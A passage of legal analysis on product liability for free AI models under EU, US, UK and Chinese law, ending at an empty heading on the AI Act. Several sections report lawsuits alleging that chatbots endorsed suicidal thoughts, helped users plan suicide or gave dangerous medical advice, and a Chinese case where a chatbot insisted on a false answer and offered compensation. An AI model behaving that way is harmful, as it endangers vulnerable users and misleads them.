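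## EU product liability: when a free model is a defective product

Under the Digital Content Directive, a person who follows a chatbot's wrong dosage advice can claim only against the business she has a contract with, and only if she gave it money or certain personal data. The Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) has neither condition. It requires the manufacturer of a defective product to compensate the people the product injures, even if the manufacturer took every care. Someone who borrowed the user's phone and followed the same advice can claim as well. But the injured person must show that the model is a product, that its maker supplied it in the course of a commercial activity, and that a defect in it caused the harm.

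### Which releases the new rules cover

The Directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. As first published, it covered only products released after 9 December. The 1985 directive covers only those released before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product released on that day. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

The 1985 Directive still governs earlier releases, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3. It also imposes liability without fault, but it does not mention software. In 2023 Taylor Wessing described the resulting uncertainty, especially about software that people obtain separately from a device. This uncertainty makes a claim harder for someone hurt by an older model.

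The date of release is not always clear. Under recital 40, an update that substantially changes a product counts as a new release, so a chatbot launched in 2023 could come under the new rules if its provider switches it to a very different model in 2027. For model weights, the date may depend on whether each copy counts separately. EU guidance on physical products treats each item separately, so a kettle first sold in 2027 is a new product even if its design dates from 2020. If courts took the same approach to files, a copy of DeepSeek V4 downloaded in January 2027 might count as new. They could equally decide that a publisher releases a file only once, when it uploads it.

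Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October and the consultation closed on 12 November, but Januschewsky had still found no government bill by 4 December.

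If a country misses the deadline, an injured person cannot rely directly on the Directive against a private company, because directives bind states. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows. This may not help much in Austria, where the 1988 act defines a product as a tangible thing. The injured person might instead be able to sue the state for the loss its delay caused.

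### Software, services and information

According to Recital 13, software, including AI systems, is a product whether people install it or use it over the internet. Information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of an e-book or "the mere source code of software". Services as such are also outside the Directive.

A hosted chatbot could be either software or a service. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), a paper by seven law professors, compares the distinction to owning a car versus taking a taxi. It proposes asking who uses the software, based on who chose the tool, decides when to run it, types the input and checks the output first. Under this test, a chatbot is a product because its user does all of these things. If a nurse at an insurance company consults a model before phoning a patient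 back, the patient receives a service. The professors call their view tentative because the Court of Justice of the European Union has not ruled on the point.

A company might accept that its chatbot is a product but argue that a wrong dose it gives is only information. It would rely on *Krone* (2021), a case about an Austrian newspaper that told readers to treat rheumatic pain by covering the skin with grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the CJEU held that bad advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product. In *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, Bertuzzi (2024) thought AI companies might try this argument but noted that the newspaper case was much simpler.

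The European Law Institute uses variations on the horseradish recipe to show when a provider should no longer be able to argue that an output is only information. A misprinted recipe is information if a social media platform merely displays what someone else posted, but if the platform's AI composes the recipe from several sources and gets the time wrong, the software itself has caused the injury. By the same reasoning, a health app that reproduces a medicine's leaflet, misprint included, passes on information. An app that summarises a correct leaflet and multiplies the dose by ten is defective software, or at least the firm cannot escape liability by calling the answer information.

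Downloadable weights are harder to classify. A publisher could argue that a file of numbers resembles a media file because it contains no instructions and does nothing until another program loads it. Under Recital 16, digital files as such are not products, except those that control machines such as 3D printers. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, defines software as consisting of computer code, and weights are not code in the usual sense.

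However, an e-book harms people only through what they read in it, whereas weights determine what a program does when it runs. Recital 13's description of software as able to cause damage "through its execution" fits a model well. Nobody reads weights, whereas programmers write source code partly for other people to read. The recital also makes the method of supply irrelevant, so it would be odd to treat the same model as a product on its maker's server but as mere information on a user's laptop. Courts will probably treat weights as software, particularly when the download includes the code needed to run them. The small firm behind the adapted app cannot argue that it supplied only information, because a finished app is plainly software.

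### When free supply is commercial

A manufacturer is liable only if it supplied the product, or first used it, in the course of a commercial activity. Under Article 4(7), supply can be commercial "whether in return for payment or free of charge". Recital 26 gives as examples products supplied in a sponsoring campaign and products made for a publicly funded service.

The publicly funded example reflects *Veedfald* (2001), a case under the 1985 Directive. A Danish hospital prepared a donated kidney for Henning Veedfald by flushing it with a defective fluid that another hospital's pharmacy had made, and the kidney became unusable. The same county ran both hospitals, and Veedfald did not have to pay for his treatment. The county relied on a defence for makers who had acted neither for an economic purpose nor in the course of business. The CJEU rejected this because making the fluid was an economic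 activity, not charity, even though taxpayers funded it. The county had admitted that a private hospital would have been liable.

*Veedfald* may also matter for companies that use AI to provide a service. The European Law Institute suggests that a company that develops defective software for its own use could be liable as the software's manufacturer, as the county was for the fluid. An insurer whose nurses relied on a defective model could then be liable as its manufacturer if the insurer had built the model, but not if it had bought it from another company. The CJEU has not yet decided whether the ruling extends to software so closely tied to a service.

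Article 2(2) of the Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under recital 14, contributing to such software does not count as supplying it on the market. Putting it on an open repository does not count either, unless this is part of a commercial activity, and the same applies in principle to supply by non-profit organisations. But supply is commercial if recipients pay a price or provide personal data that the supplier uses for anything except improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

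The free chatbot is clearly commercial, even if the model behind it is open source, because the company shows advertisements and trains on the chats. The adapted app is commercial if the firm earns money from it or uses it to attract customers for something else. If a retired nurse had built the app as a hobby, with no advertisements and no other use of people's data, she would probably not be liable under the Directive.

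The exclusion most clearly protects the university model. A claimant could cite *Veedfald* and argue that taxpayers fund university research, as they funded the hospital in that case. But the hospital was treating a patient, a service that private hospitals sell, whereas the research group publishes its results for anyone to use. Recital 14 also gives research as a reason for the exclusion. The group would be in a weaker position if it charged companies for a licence, or if it collected downloaders' email addresses and used them to promote a spin-off company.

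### Free weights next to a paid service

The released model is the hardest of the four cases because its publisher charges for access to the hosted model but not for the weights. The hosted version is commercial, but the publisher could argue that the download is not, since recital 14 mentions only a price and personal data, and people can download the weights without providing either. Most people who download them may never become customers, and some will use them to compete with the publisher's paid service.

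The recital's wording, however, favours the claimant. It describes supply for a price or data as commercial, but does not state that all other supply is non-commercial. Its exception for repositories would also have little effect if only supply for a price or data were commercial, because repository downloads are usually free and often anonymous. If supplying a product as part of a sponsoring campaign is commercial, supplying a free model that advertises a paid one probably is too.

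Taylor Wessing raised the same doubt about the Commission's original proposal. Under the Commission's Blue Guide to EU product rules, supply is commercial when it takes place in a business-related context, which depends on factors such as how regularly the supplier provides goods, what the goods are and what the supplier intends. Free software can therefore be commercial, especially when the supplier offers it alongside paid services such as maintenance. A company that releases a new model every few months and links each download page to its paid service would find it difficult to argue that the downloads are non-commercial. Januschewsky, a software developer in Austria, tentatively reached a similar view about free tools on a company's website.

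The answer is less clear if the free model has little to do with what the company sells. Suppose a supermarket chain publishes a model its staff trained to recognise garden birds. The chain is a business, but releasing the model may not be part of its business activity. A developer could also move its open releases to a non-profit foundation. Recital 14 would help the foundation, but a court might still find the supply commercial if the foundation existed mainly to bring the developer customers.

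A restrictive licence matters less than it first appears. Recital 14 describes open-source software much as the Digital Content Directive does, so there are the same doubts about whether it covers a model with a licence like Kimi K3's, or weights released without the training code, even under the MIT License. It probably does not cover a model whose licence forbids particular uses, such as surveillance.

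A publisher that loses the exclusion can still avoid liability, like any other manufacturer, by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, both of which require a commercial activity. A research group that forbids military use of its model would lose the exclusion but could still rely on this defence. A company that publishes weights commercially can be liable even under the most permissive licence. The licence mostly affects how easily a publisher can show that its supply was not commercial, since recital 14's favourable guidance on repositories and non-profit organisations applies only to open-source software.

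### What makes a model defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, regardless of what the particular user believed. Because it concerns safety rather than usefulness, a chatbot is not defective merely because it refuses to discuss medicines. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presents the product, how people can be expected to use it, and the needs of the group it is meant for.

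The circumstances listed in Article 7 do not include price. The list is not exhaustive, so a company could still argue that people expect less of a free product, but for dosage advice that argument is as weak here as it is in a contract claim.

If the adapted app tells a user to take ten tablets when the safe dose is one, that does not automatically prove a defect. The European Law Institute points out that the public is not entitled to absolute safety, and that some errors in software are largely unavoidable. An app that gets one dose in 10,000 dangerously wrong would give about a hundred dangerous answers in a million. The firm might argue that no one could expect better, but a simple check of each answer against a table of maximum doses could have stopped many of those errors. The claimant would probably do better to argue that the missing check was the defect than to argue about an acceptable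 error rate. It remains disputed whether courts may decide such cases by comparing the cost of a precaution with the risk it removes.

Warnings help the firm less here than in a contract dispute. According to recital 31, a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by adding a warning, or avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A notice to check every answer would therefore not excuse a tenfold overdose. A prominent statement that a model is only for research could still matter, because it affects who is likely to use the model and for what.

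A provider also gains little by arguing that the model's output was unpredictable. According to Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. A product meant to prevent harm can also be defective because it does nothing. For example, an app for checking whether two medicines are safe together could be defective if it fails to warn about a dangerous combination.

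Courts may judge the safety of hosted and downloaded models as of different dates. They normally use the date of release, but if the manufacturer still controls the product after that, they use the date when it gives up control. If it still has control when the damage occurs, the relevant date is the date of the damage, according to the explanatory notes in the German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). A free chatbot that its provider still controls would therefore have to meet the safety standards of the day it injured somebody, while weights that their publisher no longer controls would have to meet only those of an earlier day. A safer new version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

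### Losses the Directive covers

Only individuals can claim, and only for the kinds of damage listed in Article 6. These are death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless it is used exclusively for work; and loss or corruption of data that is not used for work. The user who took ten tablets could claim her medical costs and lost earnings, and compensation for pain if national law allows it. According to Januschewsky, the new rules also remove a €500 deductible for property damage.

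Recital 24 excludes purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination, unless they come with damage that the Directive covers. This leaves out much of the harm that chatbots can do. Someone who misses a tax deadline because of a chatbot's wrong answer, or loses her savings by following its investment advice, has no claim under the Directive and would need another basis, such as contract or negligence.

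The rules on professional use differ for property and data, which can produce odd results. If a chatbot's wiring advice starts a fire that destroys a laptop used for both work and family photographs, the owner can claim for the laptop because she did not use it exclusively for work. But if an AI agent deletes a folder that she uses for both purposes, she cannot claim for the files, because the data rule excludes any professional use. She also has no financial loss to claim if she can restore the files from a backup at no cost. The law professor Wagner (2024) criticised the exclusion of commercial property because he saw no good reason to treat business interests worse than private ones. He expected national law to keep filling the gap.

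### Proving a dosage injury

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A saved chat proves little beyond what the model answered. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order can include documents that the defendant has to compile, but the court must limit it to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.

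Open weights may make this easier. An expert can download the same version of the model and ask it the same question thousands of times. With a hosted chatbot, the company may have replaced the model since the injury, so the claimant depends on the company's records. For the adapted app, testing the original weights is not enough, because the small firm's fine-tuning could have caused the error.

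Article 10 also lets courts presume a defect when the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it should, when the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or when there is an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle exploding in normal use. A user could rely on the second ground if an app that recommends doses legally counts as a medical device and the firm skipped the required safety assessment. A tenfold overdose may qualify as an obvious malfunction, but a slightly excessive dose for a patient with an unusual kidney condition probably would not. The European Law Institute observes that this last presumption works best where people can clearly tell whether a product is working properly.

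In technically complex cases, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if proving them would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely. Under Recital 48, machine learning is an example of complex technology, and a claimant need not explain how an AI system works. Christiane Wendehorst, one of the seven professors, told Bertuzzi that this provision was a "loose cannon" because national courts could use it in unexpected ways. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

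Causation is also difficult to prove because the user took the tablets herself. Once she has proved a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect, and poisoning is typical of overdose advice. But the European Law Institute notes that national law decides how far the user's own decision affects the causal link, and member states differ. A court can also reduce her compensation if she was careless, for instance by ignoring the maximum dose printed on the box. It cannot reduce the company's liability merely because someone else, such as a pharmacist, failed to notice the error.

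A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, unless the member state has removed this defence. DeepSeek told the Italian authority that nobody in the industry knew how to eliminate hallucinations. That would not be enough, because developers have known about hallucinations for years, and the defence does not cover a discoverable defect even if nobody can fix it. The defence might help if a model gave safe answers in all known tests but failed on some phrasing that no available method could have revealed.

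An injured person has three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### When the provider is outside the EU

Many developers of free models are based in China or the United States. They are liable under the Directive if they place a model on the EU market, but a judgment may be hard to enforce against a company with no assets in Europe. Article 8 therefore makes certain other businesses liable alongside them.

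One of these is the importer, the business that places a product from outside the EU on the EU market. For a hosted chatbot, this could be the developer's European subsidiary, if the subsidiary supplies the service. Model weights may have no importer. If a Chinese developer offers its weights to Europeans through a repository, it may have placed them on the EU market itself. In that case, a Belgian company that later downloads the model and offers it to customers would be only a distributor, even though it looks like an importer.

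The injured person can also sue the manufacturer's authorised representative, a person or company in the EU that the manufacturer has appointed in writing to carry out specific tasks. Some EU safety laws require foreign manufacturers to appoint one. A representative can therefore be liable for an injury even if it agreed only to handle paperwork for the authorities. If there is neither an importer nor a representative in the EU, liability can pass to a fulfilment service provider, which stores, packs, addresses or dispatches goods for others. This is of little use with AI models, because they are not physically shipped.

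A distributor is any other business in the supply chain that makes the product available on the market. It is liable only if the injured person cannot identify a responsible business in the EU and the distributor, within a month of being asked, names neither such a business nor the distributor that supplied it. Naming a manufacturer in Hangzhou is not enough under the wording of Article 8(3), because the business has to be established in the EU. A European host of a Chinese model could therefore be liable for a defect it had no part in creating.

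A repository such as Hugging Face can be liable as a distributor if it supplies models commercially itself. If it only stores files for others, it can be liable in the same way only if it meets two conditions. It must be a platform on which consumers can make contracts with traders, and it must present the model so that an average consumer would think the platform, or someone under its control, was providing it. A download page headed with the developer's name is unlikely to give that impression. The repository takes a greater risk if it runs the model in its own chat window under its own brand, because a business that presents itself as the manufacturer is liable as one.

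If none of these businesses is liable, or if the liable ones are insolvent, Article 8(5) allows but does not require member states to compensate the injured person through a national scheme.

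## Product liability for free AI outside the EU

The EU's new Directive treats software as a product and accepts that free supply can be commercial. American, British and Chinese law also impose strict liability for defective products, but there someone hurt by a free AI model must show in court both that the model is a product and that a supplier who charged nothing is a seller, or at least distributes products commercially. These are separate questions, though lawyers often treat them as one because the answer to both is yes when ordinary goods are sold. For example, a volunteer who hands out old toasters supplies a product but is not in the business of selling, while a company that charges for a chatbot is in business even if a court decides that the chatbot is a service.

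### Software as a service or as speech

*AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) explains that American courts long dealt with faulty software mainly under contract law, relying on the terms users accept before running a program. The courts regarded software as a service, which strict liability does not cover. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces that exemption to judges' wish to hold professionals such as doctors, accountants and architects liable only for carelessness, because they use their judgement for each client. One California court described a service as "direct human action or human performance". A chatbot fits that description poorly, because no employee considers the user's question before the model answers it.

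Courts also kept words and ideas out of product law. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), cites several examples, including a case in which a mother blamed a video game for her son's stabbing. The judges in these cases distinguished an object from the ideas it carries, so a book could be a defective product because of poisonous ink but not because of dangerous opinions. AI companies can argue that the same reasoning keeps a chatbot's answers out of product law.

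Courts tested both arguments in cases about advertising-funded social media before they did so in cases about chatbots. In 2023 one California judge called Facebook more like a service than a product, without deciding whether its recommendation algorithms might be products. Another, handling a large group of social media cases, held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims go ahead. A federal judge in California examined the platforms feature by feature and found some alleged defects comparable to defects in physical goods. Although ordinary accounts are free, the judges disagreed about whether the platforms were products, not about price.

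### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character A.I. is an app in which chatbots play characters, such as celebrities and therapists. Sewell Setzer began using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and became intensely attached to a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its two founders and Google.

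The app was free, but Sewell had upgraded to the premium version at $9.99 a month, so the case did not test whether a user who has paid nothing can sue. The defendants mainly argued that the app was a service and that the US Constitution's protection of free speech barred the claims.

Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. Florida follows section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which does not define "product", so she looked at how other courts had treated apps. In one case, a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. A Florida court held that the app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app itself rather than the ideas it conveyed.

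Conway sorted Garcia's complaints in the same way. Some were about content, such as what the characters said about sex and suicide. Others were about design, namely that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no means of reporting problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects.

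On free speech, she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She relied on a Supreme Court opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to an AI tool.

The line between design and content is less clear for medical advice. If the adapted app recommends ten times the safe dose, the mistake is in the content of its answer, but the user could still blame the lack of a dosage check, which is a design choice. Since a claimant can blame almost any bad answer on a missing safeguard, Conway's distinction may exclude few claims. A stricter judge might respond that a complaint about what a chatbot wrote is still about content, even if a lawyer describes it as a complaint about design.

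*Garcia* is an early ruling by a single trial judge, who had to assume that the mother's allegations were true and who refused to certify the decision for an immediate appeal. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that wins at this stage may give claimants "false hope". The case never went to trial. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI settled, and *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company was bankrupt by October 2026.

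The bankruptcy suggests that a company offering a free service may earn too little from its users to compensate them, so it matters whether they can also sue a richer company behind it. Conway also let the case against Google continue, as Law360 reported in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

### Lawsuits over ChatGPT and Gemini

Most of the later cases are in California. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing. In its order, the court calls them the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Coordination puts similar cases before one judge and does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether unpaid users can sue. McWaters and Stubblefield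 therefore read too much into the title when they see it as further evidence that courts are willing to embrace product liability claims against AI companies.

The best known of the California cases concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. He had reportedly opened a paid account a few months earlier. His parents' *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* alleges bad design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence, so that the claims can proceed under one if they fail under the other. OpenAI says in its defence that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services and people he trusted more than 100 times, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the court had not resolved whether OpenAI owed a duty, ChatGPT was defective, or ChatGPT caused the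 death.

Another OpenAI case arose after Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates blamed ChatGPT. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause the lawsuit over Soelberg's death because of the state lawsuit over his mother's. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused and accused the company of "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law", according to Courthouse News. He found substantial doubt that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, the Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling concerned only the overlap between the two lawsuits, so it did not depend on whether Soelberg had paid for ChatGPT.

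The claim over Adams's death raises the payment question in a different form, because the complaint concerns ChatGPT's responses to her son rather than her own use of it. Several states, including Florida and California, extend strict liability to bystanders whom a defective product foreseeably injures. If ChatGPT is a product and OpenAI is a commercial supplier, it should not matter that Adams was not a customer.

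Google faces similar claims over its Gemini chatbot. Joel Gavalas sued in March 2026 over the suicide of his son Jonathan, who had upgraded to Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Gavalas v Google Gemini Wrongful Death 2026* (2026). That upgrade was not necessarily a paid one. In May, Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that product liability does not suit a chatbot's changing outputs, as Mealey's reported in *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

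A lawsuit filed in November 2026 could test free use more directly. According to *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the plaintiff's lawyers at the EdTech Law Center, the 13-year-old girl came across Gemini in Google's search engine on a school laptop without looking for it. Within a few months she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it, and the lawyers allege that it helped her plan her suicide. She is suing over defective design and failure to warn, among other things. Google Search is free, so she seems to have made no purchase that she could rely on. Her lawyers might argue that the school's purchase of the laptop was enough.

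Two further lawsuits allege errors similar to the dosage error in the adapted app. A Florida pastor blames ChatGPT's medical advice for delaying his treatment before a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If these cases go to judgment, they may show whether a court will treat wrong medical instructions as a design defect.

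Four more people sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 14 October 2026, and the organisation behind the suits expected them to join the coordinated cases, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible. No American appeal court appears to have decided that a chatbot is a product, and no court appears to have ruled on whether its maker can escape strict liability because the user paid nothing.

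### Whether a free supplier is a seller

*Garcia* is of some indirect help on the seller question. Conway quotes the *Restatement (Third)*'s description of a product as property "distributed commercially", which does not require a sale. She also notes that Florida's Supreme Court had extended strict liability to businesses that lease products, because the reasons for holding sellers liable applied to them too. Section 20 of the same *Restatement* also covers promotional gifts.

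Conway also quotes a federal magistrate judge's report on the dating app Grindr, which has a free version with advertisements. The magistrate judge stressed that Grindr had designed and marketed the app and earned revenue from it. The report has little authority because the parties ended the case before the trial judge decided whether to adopt it, but its reasoning would easily cover the free chatbot.

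California courts have their own test for businesses that are neither the manufacturer nor the retailer. They ask whether the business benefited financially, whether it was integral to getting the product to consumers, and whether it could influence how others made or distributed the product. The company behind the free chatbot would meet all three conditions if advertising revenue counts as a financial benefit. Some versions of the test refer to a benefit from the product's sale, so the company could dispute that condition. The publisher of the released model benefits only indirectly, when the free copy attracts customers to its hosted service.

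The reasons for strict liability apply unevenly to free products. Sharkey lists several, including the maker's ability to spread the cost of accidents by buying insurance or raising its prices. A company with advertisers or paying subscribers can spread the cost over them, but a university research group with no income from its model would have to pay for insurance out of its research budget. Another reason Sharkey gives is that a maker is better placed than its customers to test a product and track its failures, which is true whether or not anyone pays for the product.

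Sharkey would let a claim proceed as a product claim whenever it concerns a risk of grave and widespread harm. A popular free chatbot would qualify more easily than an expensive program with fifty users. This test has some appeal, because a free product often spreads faster than a paid one. But product status would then depend on how many people the software might hurt, which is an odd way to classify it. A user of an obscure health app could be injured as badly as a ChatGPT user but have a weaker claim.

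### What negligence adds

If a court decides that a model is not a product or that its provider is not a seller, the injured person can still sue for negligence. Conway held that the defendants arguably owed Sewell a duty of care because, "by releasing Character A.I. to the public", they had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. That reasoning depends on the release, so it does not require a sale.

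Social media cases again provide the best evidence that providers of free services can be liable. The Californian judge who held that platforms were not products still allowed negligence claims to continue. In March 2026, a jury in one of those cases, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed a young user (SCOCAblog, *The platform is the product*). Users of free, advertising-funded services can therefore win at trial even where strict liability is not available. A jury verdict does not bind other courts, but it gives companies a reason to settle.

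Strict liability and negligence claims are also more alike than their names suggest. Strict liability is strictest for manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its intended design, such as a bottle with a hairline crack. Nearly all complaints about chatbots concern the design or the warnings. Sharkey explains that most American courts judge a design by weighing the product's risks against its benefits, and judge warnings by what was reasonable. A negligence claim would involve much the same evidence, such as what a dosage check would have cost and how many errors it would have caught.

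Negligence is still harder to prove when a developer did everything that a careful company would do and the model was dangerous anyway. A claim can also fail if the harm was not foreseeable. A widow has sued OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's answer that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. A provider could hardly make the same argument about dosage advice, because a person who asks how many tablets to take will probably follow the answer.

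Some claims do not depend on whether an AI model counts as a product. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over false accusations by Bard, Gemini's predecessor (Claims Journal, 2026). Bard was free, but a defamation claim does not require a purchase. The attorneys general of eight states also sued OpenAI in October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, and their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice.

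### Publishers of open weights

No court appears to have ruled on a claim that published model weights injured someone. Courts have decided copyright claims against companies that publish weights, including Meta and Stability AI, but those cases concern the material used to train the models, not the models' safety.

*Garcia* would help someone who sued the publisher of the released model less than it helps the user of a finished app. Conway relied on features of an app, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, and a file of weights has no registration page where the publisher could check ages. The publisher's design choices lie mostly in the training and affect users only through the model's answers, so a claim about those choices looks more like a complaint about content. On the other hand, a downloaded file is harder to call a service than a chatbot that runs on a company's own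 computers.

The duty of care also fits published weights imperfectly, because Conway tied it to control over the risk, and a publisher loses most of that control on release. A claimant would therefore do better to criticise the testing before release than a failure to repair existing copies.

### Proposals in the US Congress

In September 2025, Democratic senator Dick Durbin and Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would largely settle both questions by statute. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law. Under the bill, a developer is, broadly, anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system for their own use or for others. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates one for themselves or for others.

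Neither definition depends on charging a price. Under the bill as introduced, the companies behind the free chatbot and the released model would both be developers. The small firm that fine-tuned the health app would be a deployer, and also a developer if its changes were substantial. The definition of developer seems to cover the university group too, even though it earns nothing. In this respect the bill is stricter than the EU's Directive, which excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

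Congress had not passed the AI LEAD Act by late September 2026, and the bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current term ends in early January 2027. Senator Durbin, who did not stand for re-election, leaves the Senate at the same time. In late September, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, partly in response to cyberattacks by AI agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

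### The UK's business-supply defence

British law is clearer about free supply than about software. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's 1985 directive, makes producers strictly liable for defective products, and its definition of supply expressly includes gifts. A producer who gives a product away has a defence on that ground only if it proves that it did not supply the product in the course of a business and did not make it with a view to profit. Someone who knits toys for a children's ward could rely on this defence, but a company that publishes model weights to attract customers could not, because it supplies them in the course of its business even if it charges nothing.

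The university group could probably show that it was not seeking a profit. It is less certain whether the group acted in the course of a business, because the Act's definition of "business" includes the activities of public authorities. A court would have to decide whether a university is a public authority, and whether Parliament meant the definition to cover publishing research.

The main obstacle for British claimants is the word "product", which the Act defines as goods or electricity, without mentioning software. In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), a dispute over a faulty program for a local tax, Sir Iain Glidewell suggested in the Court of Appeal that a disk containing a program is goods but the program itself is not. His remark concerned sales law and does not bind courts in injury cases. Applied to AI, it would make a model a product if supplied on a memory stick but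 not if downloaded. The danger is the same either way, so this would be a poor basis for a safety rule.

The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, began reviewing the Act in 2025, partly because of doubts about how it applies to software and AI. Any change to the definition would need legislation. Until then, someone harmed by following a downloaded model's wrong dosage advice has a better chance with a negligence claim, which does not depend on whether the model counts as goods.

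### China's first ruling on a chatbot's false answers

The Hangzhou Internet Court held that a generative AI chatbot was a service, not a product, in a case that Chinese media reported in January 2026. A man had sued for 9,999 yuan after the chatbot answered his question about a university's campuses with false information. When he objected, it insisted that it was right, offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in that court.

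The court dismissed his claim. It held that the chatbot could not make a binding promise, since it is not a legal person and the company had not authorised it to make such an offer. The judges applied the ordinary fault rule instead of strict liability because they thought that a chatbot has no single intended use against which to check its quality, that its developer cannot fully predict or control its answers, and that strict liability might hold back innovation. Under the fault rule, the company had to remove unlawful content, warn users clearly about errors and take the usual technical steps to improve accuracy. The court found that the company had done so and that the man had not proved any loss. Its reasoning did not depend on whether he had paid.

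The error in this case, a wrong campus, is much less serious than a wrong dose. The judges' reasons also apply less strongly to a health app, because it has a narrow purpose and a firm can check it against published dosage tables. Other Chinese courts do not have to follow the decision.

If another court did treat a model as a product, free supply could still make a claim difficult. China's Product Quality Law defines products as things processed or manufactured "for sale". The publisher of the released model could argue that it never offered the weights for sale, while a claimant would answer that the free copy promotes the hosted service.

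A group led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed a draft AI law with rules specifically for open releases. The draft, which has no legal force, would exempt from liability anyone who shares components for AI development free and open source, if they publicly and clearly explain what the components do and what the safety risks are. Anyone who releases an AI system in the same way could have their liability reduced or removed if they showed that they had a compliance system meeting national standards and had taken suitable safety measures. A company the size of Alibaba could claim the same protection as a university laboratory, and would probably find it easier to prove compliance.

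## Safety regulation and its exemptions for open models

Unlike liability rules, safety regulation binds suppliers before anyone is hurt. Public authorities enforce it, so it rarely gives an injured user a claim against the supplier. Three EU safety laws could cover a free model: the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the General Product Safety Regulation. The first two have lighter rules for open releases but define such releases differently. The General Product Safety Regulation has no open-source exemption.

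### What open models escape under the AI Act

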